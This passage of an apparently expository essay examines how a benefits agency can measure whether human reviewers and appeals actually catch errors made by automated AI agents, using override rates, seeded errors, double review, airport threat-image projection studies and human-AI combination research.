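| Correct refusals appealed | All appeals in the month | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 61 | 66% |
| 1% | 105 | 38% |
| 10% | 600 | 7% |

The agents are equally accurate in all three rows. If the agency made appeals easier and many people with weak cases appealed, its reversal rate would fall even though its decisions had not improved. A manager whose bonus depended on a low reversal rate could also lower the rate by settling strong cases informally before anyone recorded an appeal.

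The American figures on care after a hospital stay fit this pattern, since the kind of care with the fewest appeals had the highest reversal rate. But in traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, people appealed against 6.4 per cent of denials in 2022 and won only 28.7 per cent of those appeals, so who appeals is only part of the explanation. The agency would have to check a random sample of all refusals, including those of people who never complained, to learn the overall error rate.

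### What appeals correct in the benefits agency

On an average day the agency's agents wrongly refuse 25 claimants. If 10 per cent of those claimants appeal and 80 per cent of their appeals succeed, appeals correct 2 of the refusals, and the other 23 people remain without money they are entitled to.

The agents also make 25 wrong awards a day, which nobody appeals. Most recipients don't know about the error, and those who do have little reason to report it. It may surface a year later, when the agency demands the money back and the claimant appeals against the demand. Appeals therefore leave 48 of the day's 50 errors uncorrected. Even if everyone with a wrong refusal appealed, appeals would correct only 20 of the 50, all of them wrong refusals.

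### Learning from appeals

An appeal can do more good by exposing a fault than by correcting one decision. If only 2 in 25 wrong refusals end in a successful appeal, there are about 12 wrong refusals for each successful appeal. The agents may therefore have mistaken a year-to-date total for a month's pay for about 11 people besides the payslip claimant, if those people appeal at the average rate.

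To find other claims with the same error, the agency has to record more than "refusal reversed". The reviewer should note which fact was wrong and which agent entered it. Staff can then search for claims in which the monthly earnings came from a box labelled as a yearly total. They should reopen those claims without waiting to be asked. The team that runs the agents should add the payslip to its tests. The ICO advises institutions to analyse the results of the reviews people request, since frequent changes to decisions may indicate a fault in the system.

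This often fails because one office decides the appeals and another runs the software. The appeals staff close the file once the claimant has her money, and the technical team or outside supplier may never hear the outcome. In the naviHealth cases, a contractor issued the denials and the insurers reversed them, so the contractor could learn from the reversals only if the insurers reported them back. The inspector general questioned whether insurers were giving their contractors enough training and oversight.

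The Center for Medicare Advocacy (2026), which represents patients, cites a nursing home operator who chairs the board of a nursing home association. He says he helped his residents appeal up to 12 times to continue their stays, "winning every time". He has a financial interest in longer stays, but if his account is right, the insurer had many chances to notice that its first decisions on these residents were repeatedly overturned.

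Sometimes the institution has little reason to notice the fault behind a reversed decision. Reversing one denial costs an insurer the price of one treatment, but correcting the fault means paying to treat all the patients who never appealed. Outside pressure is weak too. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators address the cause of the high reversal rate for skilled nursing, but they did not clearly accept or reject the recommendation. Insurers also don't have to publish reversal rates by type of care, so an overall average can hide a fault in one service.

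Developers should not retrain agents on appeal results alone. Successful appeals correct only wrong refusals, so the agents would learn to award more often without learning to avoid wrong awards. They would also learn mostly from the cases of the kinds of people who appeal.

### Could appeals replace review beforehand?

Appeals lead to only two corrections a day, but the case for relying on them is stronger when reviewers' time is counted. If people appeal against 1 per cent of correct refusals, the agency gets about five appeals a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewers spend about 40 minutes for every wrong refusal they correct. Under the confidence threshold, they spend 1,440 minutes correcting 12 errors, or two hours for each. Claimants are good at selecting cases because they know their own lives, and the agency does not have to pay them to do it.

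The UK moved in this direction with its 2025 reform, which the law firm Stevens & Bolton describes as giving institutions more flexibility in return for such safeguards. The EU generally bans solely automated decisions, so an institution there can't always replace prior review with an appeals office.

The most obvious objection to review on request is delay. In the American investigations, a denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five or six days on average, and many patients pay for each extra day in hospital. A claimant can lose their home during a benefits appeal that takes a month, and receiving the arrears afterwards doesn't undo that. Similarly, a later approval can't replace the rehabilitation a stroke patient missed in the first week.

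Appeals also help some people more than others. A claimant who reads official letters easily, or whose daughter is a lawyer, has a better chance than one who is depressed or doesn't speak the language. The insurance figures don't break down appeals by income or education, so they don't show how large this gap is. The people who most need the money often struggle to fight for it, and an agency that corrected only the refusals people challenged would never correct its worst mistakes for those who didn't appeal.

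Appeals can be enough for small decisions that are easy to reverse, when the person knows the relevant facts and gets an answer within days. Refusals of basic income don't meet those conditions, so the agency needs to review decisions before they go out as well as on appeal. If its reviewers correct 12 errors beforehand, half of them refusals, 19 wrong refusals still go out and appeals correct one or two of those. Together, the two kinds of review correct only 13 or 14 errors, nearly all of them before the decisions go out.

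The agency could also use the claimant's knowledge earlier, by messaging her before it refuses the claim to ask, "We have €2,880 as your pay for June. Is that right?" She would answer "no" and attach the payslip, and a reviewer could settle it before she lost any money. Some people won't reply, and the agency shouldn't take their silence as agreement, so in those claims a reviewer would have to check the fact that the refusal depends on.

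## How to measure whether review works

The figure of 13 or 14 corrected errors a day depends on the assumption that reviewers catch 60 per cent of the wrong decisions they see. A real agency would not know its catch rate. Its software would show only how many decisions the reviewers had changed, and managers might mistake that number for a measure of quality.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

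The override rate is the share of reviewed decisions that reviewers change. It adds corrections and new mistakes together:

*override rate = e·d + (1−e)·f*

Here *e* is the error rate among the claims that reviewers see. The agency can observe the left side of the equation but none of the three quantities on the right. If reviewers change 1 per cent of decisions, they may be catching every error from a system that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, or only one error in five from a system that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that reviewers may almost never override software because it is excellent or because they rely on it too much.

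Higher rates of changed decisions are no easier to interpret. Two teams could each review 96 selected claims, 20 of them wrongly decided, and each change 15 decisions. If one team corrects 12 errors and changes 3 correct decisions to wrong ones, it leaves 11 wrong decisions. If the other corrects 5 errors and introduces 10, it leaves 25, which is 5 more than there would have been without review.

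A target for overrides would make matters worse. Green points out that some official guidance treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding, which pushes staff to disagree more often. But if the agency's reviewers had to change 10 per cent of 96 random claims, they would make about ten changes to a set with only about five errors, so at least half of the changes would be wrong.

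A manager can learn more than the correction rate shows by reading some of the decisions that reviewers changed and some that they left alone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with such case reviews, because a high rate is not necessarily good.

### Does review remove more errors than it adds?

The two parts of the override rate work in opposite directions, since *e·d* is the errors removed per claim and *(1−e)·f* is the errors added. Review reduces the total only if the first is larger, which means

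*f < e·d/(1−e)*

The earlier examples assumed that reviewers wrongly change 1 per cent of correct decisions. With a less flattering 4 per cent, and *d* still at 60 per cent, the result depends on which claims the reviewers read:

| | 96 selected claims | 96 random claims |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 20 | 4.8 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 2.9 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Wrong after review | 11.0 | 5.6 |
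| Review helps if *f* is below | 15.8% | 3.2% |

The same reviewers, working equally well, on balance remove nine errors a day from the selected claims and add almost one to the random claims. With these values of *d* and *f*, review helps only when more than 6.25 per cent of the claims are wrong. Reviewers therefore need to be more accurate when the agents make fewer errors. If the agents' error rate fell to 1 per cent, reviewers of random claims would have to keep *f* below 0.6 per cent for review to help.

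This is a reason to treat the random sample as a measurement rather than ordinary review. When a reviewer disagrees with a decision in that sample, a second person should confirm the error before the agency changes anything.

The count weights all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. Reviewing the random claims would still do more good than harm if each error removed did at least 1.3 times as much damage as each error added. That could happen if reviewers mostly turned wrong refusals into awards and their own mistakes were mostly small overpayments. The count also leaves out staff time and the delay to claimants. It omits, too, the benefit of a correction that exposes a fault in the agents and so prevents a hundred later errors.

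An institution has to measure *f* separately, because it won't notice the spoiled decisions if it looks only for missed errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found this problem among language models that checked other systems' work on compliance tasks. In 4,551 judgements, elaborate records of procedure made some models confidently reject correct work, though they did not make the models miss errors. An overall accuracy score did not reveal the shift towards rejection. The agency can test people for the same fault by giving them decisions that look odd but that it knows are correct.

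### Fictional bombs in real suitcases

Airports have long used seeded errors. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) reports that airports do this to between 1 and 4 per cent of bags. When a screener suspects a threat and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff search the bag.

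The system records the share of fictional threats that each screener finds. EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. In the first half-year, 93 tests per person gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score has consequences for someone's job, took 357 tests per person.

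By the last half-year those numbers had doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener had seen 728 images. Average scores had risen to around 90 per cent, so the screeners differed less and luck played a larger part in their ranking. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

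The airport also ran about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected fictional threats had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item. The average detection rate in the covert tests was 79 per cent, lower than for the projected threats. The projected threats were therefore useful for comparing screeners, but the scores overstated how well screeners detected real threats.

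One possible reason is that some fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners a sample of 600 such images. In about one image in six, the item lay at an unnatural angle, such as a tilted bomb in a tray where the laptop and belt lay straight. Screeners spotted these items more easily, but this distorted the overall score very little. The researchers estimate that without these images, screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of threats instead of 11.7.

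Bags with little in them were easy to check, and they inflated the detection rate much more. When the researchers left them out, the rate fell by about 10 percentage points. A real attacker would presumably choose a full bag.

Staff can also learn to recognise the tests. The US Transportation Security Administration's *Covert Testing* describes officers adapting until they consistently discover the testers' methods, and testers then switching to harder ones. Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners. Those who only ever see fictional threats, projected by the system, may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it did not project one.

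### Seeding errors among benefit claims

The benefits agency could take old claims in which someone later proved an error, change the names and dates, restore the agents' wrong decision and put the claims back in the queue. Ordinary software would have to block any resulting letter or payment. With one such claim per reviewer per day, the team would complete 50 tests in two and a half weeks.

If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent. The margin of error at the usual 95 per cent level is roughly

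*1.96 × √(d(1−d)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 0.14*

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 per cent, which means that reviewers catch between 9 and 15 of the 20 errors they see each day. To halve the margin, the agency needs four times as many tests, or ten weeks. Comparisons between colleagues take longer still. Each reviewer has had only 12 or 13 tests, and the margin for one person is about 27 points either way, so a manager who praised or disciplined someone on this basis would mostly be responding to luck. (Anthropic's planted command gave each tester a single test, which is enough to measure a large group but not an individual.)

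The margin of error covers only chance, and the choice of seeded errors can affect the result more. In the programming experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, people found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, but the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. An agency could raise its measured catch rate by seeding easier errors. As in tests of checking agents, it should seed mistakes its own agents have made, in the proportions in which they occur, and keep the mix steady from month to month. Even then the result will probably be too high, because the agency can seed only kinds of error that somebody has already found.

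The timing of feedback may also affect the result. In the same experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that a warning may make people more attentive only briefly. If the agency tells reviewers about a missed error straight away, it should not treat their reviews of the next few claims as typical.

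### Checking the same claims twice

Seeded errors measure how reviewers handle known mistakes. To learn what mistakes occur in current claims, a second reviewer can decide some of those claims from the original documents, without seeing the agents' decision or the first reviewer's. A more experienced colleague then settles any disagreements.

The second reviewer will miss errors too, but the agency can use the overlap between the two reviewers' findings to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. Suppose the claims selected in a week contain 100 errors, and each reviewer independently finds 60, with 36 found by both. The second reviewer has found 60 per cent of the errors that the first one found, so the second has presumably found about 60 per cent of all the errors. The estimated total is 60 × 60/36, or 100.

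The method underestimates the number of errors if some are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. If the two reviewers had 48 finds in common, for example, the estimate would fall to 75 errors and the first reviewer's catch rate would appear to be 80 per cent. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. Re-reviewing all 480 of a week's claims would take the whole team another week, so the agency would have to use a sample.

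A single re-review doesn't reliably give the right answer either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared reviewers' decisions about online content with answers that experts had settled. The majority decision of three reviewers scored 3.4 points higher than a single reviewer's decision in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another, on a scale that penalizes both missed violations and false alarms.

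The agency also needs to know what would have happened without review. Langer and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how a system performs with and without oversight. Part of this comparison is easy, because the software can store the agents' decision before review. The agency can then check a sample of claims carefully to establish the right answers, and count how many decisions the reviewers improved and how many they made worse.

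The agency can't learn from stored decisions how delay affects claimants, or whether it finds mistakes in some other way when nobody reviews a claim. To learn this, it has to compare claims that get a review with similar claims that don't. Withholding review from obviously doubtful claims would be hard to defend, but the agency can review only 96 claims a day anyway. It could rank the day's claims by risk, review the top 86, and choose the last ten by lot from the next 20. Those 20 are nearly equally doubtful, and an auditor could check all of them within a few weeks and correct any wrong decisions.

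Similar comparisons can test a change to the review itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people with and without an AI assistant as they checked court judgments against debtors. Those with the assistant were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The gain in accuracy varied by question, with 62 per cent fewer errors on the balance of the debt and 48 per cent fewer on the debtor's address.

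An easier source of evidence is a record of when each error was found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies note whether someone found a defect during review, afterwards, or once the product was in use. Such a record can overstate how well review works because it omits errors that no one found. If the agency's reviewers catch 60 of the week's 100 errors, and appeals and audits later reveal 10 more, the recorded catch rate will be 86 per cent instead of 60, and it would be 100 per cent if the agency never looked for errors after review.

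### Time, confidence and reconstruction

In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the hidden defect. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't.

That difference doesn't prove that slower review is better, since repairing a defect also takes time. Time per case is most useful for detecting reviews that are too fast. Nobody can read a 20-page file in 40 seconds, so a reviewer who often finishes that quickly isn't reading the files.

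Counting clicks and keystrokes would be a poor way to measure how carefully people review. In one study, participants who resolved a defect spent about 62 per cent of the task without typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who didn't, presumably because they were reading or thinking. Software that treated activity as effort would have given lower scores to the participants who resolved the defect.

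These measures show that something is wrong, but not what is causing it. The reconstruction test that Reid and colleagues propose, in which reviewers trace a finished decision back to its evidence, can help find the cause. If a reviewer misses a seeded payslip error but finds it easily when asked to trace the monthly earnings, the problem is probably attention or time. If the reviewer still can't find it, the agency should look at its screens and training first.

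### People with AI, compared with either alone

Institutions often justify review by showing that staff do better with AI than without it. That comparison doesn't test whether the AI would have done better alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. They expressed each result as a standardised difference, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. On average, people and AI together scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

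The outcome depended on which of them was better at the start. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was stronger, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. Two tasks from one study, with the same design and an equally accurate AI system, illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
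| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

These experiments mostly predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis, and found the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

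The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the results varied widely between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, the newest models are probably missing. As models improve, the AI should more often be the stronger partner.

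For the benefits agency, these results are a reason not to give a reviewer the final decision on every claim. They are a weaker reason for the selected claims, because the agents are right about only 79 per cent of those, compared with 95 per cent of all claims, and an experienced caseworker with the documents may well do better than 79 per cent. Gaube and colleagues describe three standards for oversight. The most demanding, above spotting the system's errors and taking over when it fails, is that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An agency can't tell whether it meets that standard unless it also measures how its agents perform alone.

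### The EDPS checklist

In May 2026 the EDPS turned its earlier advice on oversight into a self-assessment for EU institutions, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes several of the measures described above. Institutions should

- define indicators for oversight, such as the error detection rate, and report them to management;
- regularly inject anomalies where this harms nobody, and record how accurately and quickly operators respond;
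- audit a fixed share of decision logs, for example 10 per cent, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes;
- test from time to time how well operators decide without the system;
- document how often operators agree with each other;
- reassess the oversight arrangements whenever the system changes.

The list also covers working conditions, such as a maximum workload per shift and the right to halt the system without reprisal.

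According to the EDPS, if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution should not put it into use until it has dealt with the risks. A high number of justified overrides is therefore a reason to repair the agents, even if it also shows that the reviewers are paying attention.

The checklist lists things to measure but sets no minimum results, and the EDPS states that it isn't a formal test of compliance. An institution could tick the box for injected anomalies even if its operators missed most of them. The checklist's two example indicators, error detection and override frequency, don't separately count the correct decisions that reviewers change to wrong ones, so the agency would have to add that count itself.

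Much of this measurement depends on who holds the data. If the supplier doesn't share the agents' original decisions, the agency can't work out what its reviewers changed. DLA Piper advises buyers to settle in the contract whether they will get logs of overrides and the reasons for them, and who may pause the system when the figures look bad.

### Proof before use

Green wants institutions to test, before they adopt an algorithm, whether people can oversee it. None of the 41 policy documents in Green's 2021 review required such a test. Green would reverse the burden of proof and presume that oversight doesn't work until the institution shows that it does.

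Under the proposal, the agency must first justify, in a written report, using an algorithm for this decision at all. Some uses would be prohibited, and the more a decision calls for individual discretion, the weaker the case for automating it. The agency then tests the proposed oversight in experiments, first with members of the public, who are quick and cheap to recruit, and then with the staff who would do the job. It may go ahead only if the results suggest that the algorithm improves decisions and that people can do the checking expected of them. The report must also explain how the agency will monitor oversight afterwards, for example by looking for racial disparities in overrides.

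In the second stage, the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the plan. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The benefits agency could run such a trial with 300 closed claims, including 60 with known errors, and have its caseworkers review them under realistic time limits. The trial would show whether caseworkers catch closer to 20 or 60 per cent of the errors before any claimant depended on their reviews. It would also give elected members firmer evidence for their vote than a promise that a person will stay involved in decisions.

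Staff who know they are in a trial will probably try harder than they would on an ordinary day with a full queue. The result also goes out of date when the supplier replaces a model, which can happen several times a year. The continued monitoring Green calls for would partly address both problems, but an approval process that takes months can't restart with every update. The agency could agree in advance on the results that would trigger a new vote, such as a catch rate below 50 per cent on 200 seeded errors.

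### Cost, missing answers and other purposes

Measurement takes time that reviewers would otherwise spend on selected claims. Four seeded claims and ten random ones a day would use 14 of the agency's 96 reviews. If the selected claims it dropped to make room were typical of the rest, reviewers would see about 17 real errors a day instead of 20. Their catch rate would have to rise from 60 to 70 per cent for the agency to correct as many errors as before. That is realistic if the measurements expose a bad screen or an impossible workload and the agency acts on them, but claimants are worse off if it only files the results.

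Some decisions are harder to score because they have no answer that can be checked. Earnings can be checked against a payslip, but two experienced caseworkers can honestly disagree about whether a claimant had good cause to resign. A panel of three can produce a majority, but the majority can be wrong. For such claims, the agency could count a decision as wrong only if no panel member would defend it, and report how often the members disagree. It should not measure review only on earnings because they are easy to score, since reviewers would soon learn to concentrate on them.

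Error counts also leave out some of the reasons for involving a person. Langer and colleagues list accountability and human autonomy among the aims of oversight, alongside reducing risk. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* describes the right to object as restoring a person's status and dignity. Suppose a reviewer listens to a claimant, considers her reasons for leaving her job and correctly confirms the refusal. The review has corrected no error, but someone who can answer for the decision has heard her case.

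This objection supports hearings for people who want them, but it doesn't justify leaving review unmeasured. A reviewer who never opened the file has given the claimant neither a correct decision nor a hearing. An agency can also check whether review serves some of these purposes. It can ask claimants whether they understood the reasons and had a chance to reply, and it can test whether the named reviewer can explain the decision a week later.

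Langer and colleagues note that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement, so no measurement can settle how good review has to be. A catch rate of 60 per cent may be acceptable for decisions about late fees but indefensible for decisions about someone's only income. The agency should publish its minimum before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to set the minimum just below whatever its reviewers achieve.
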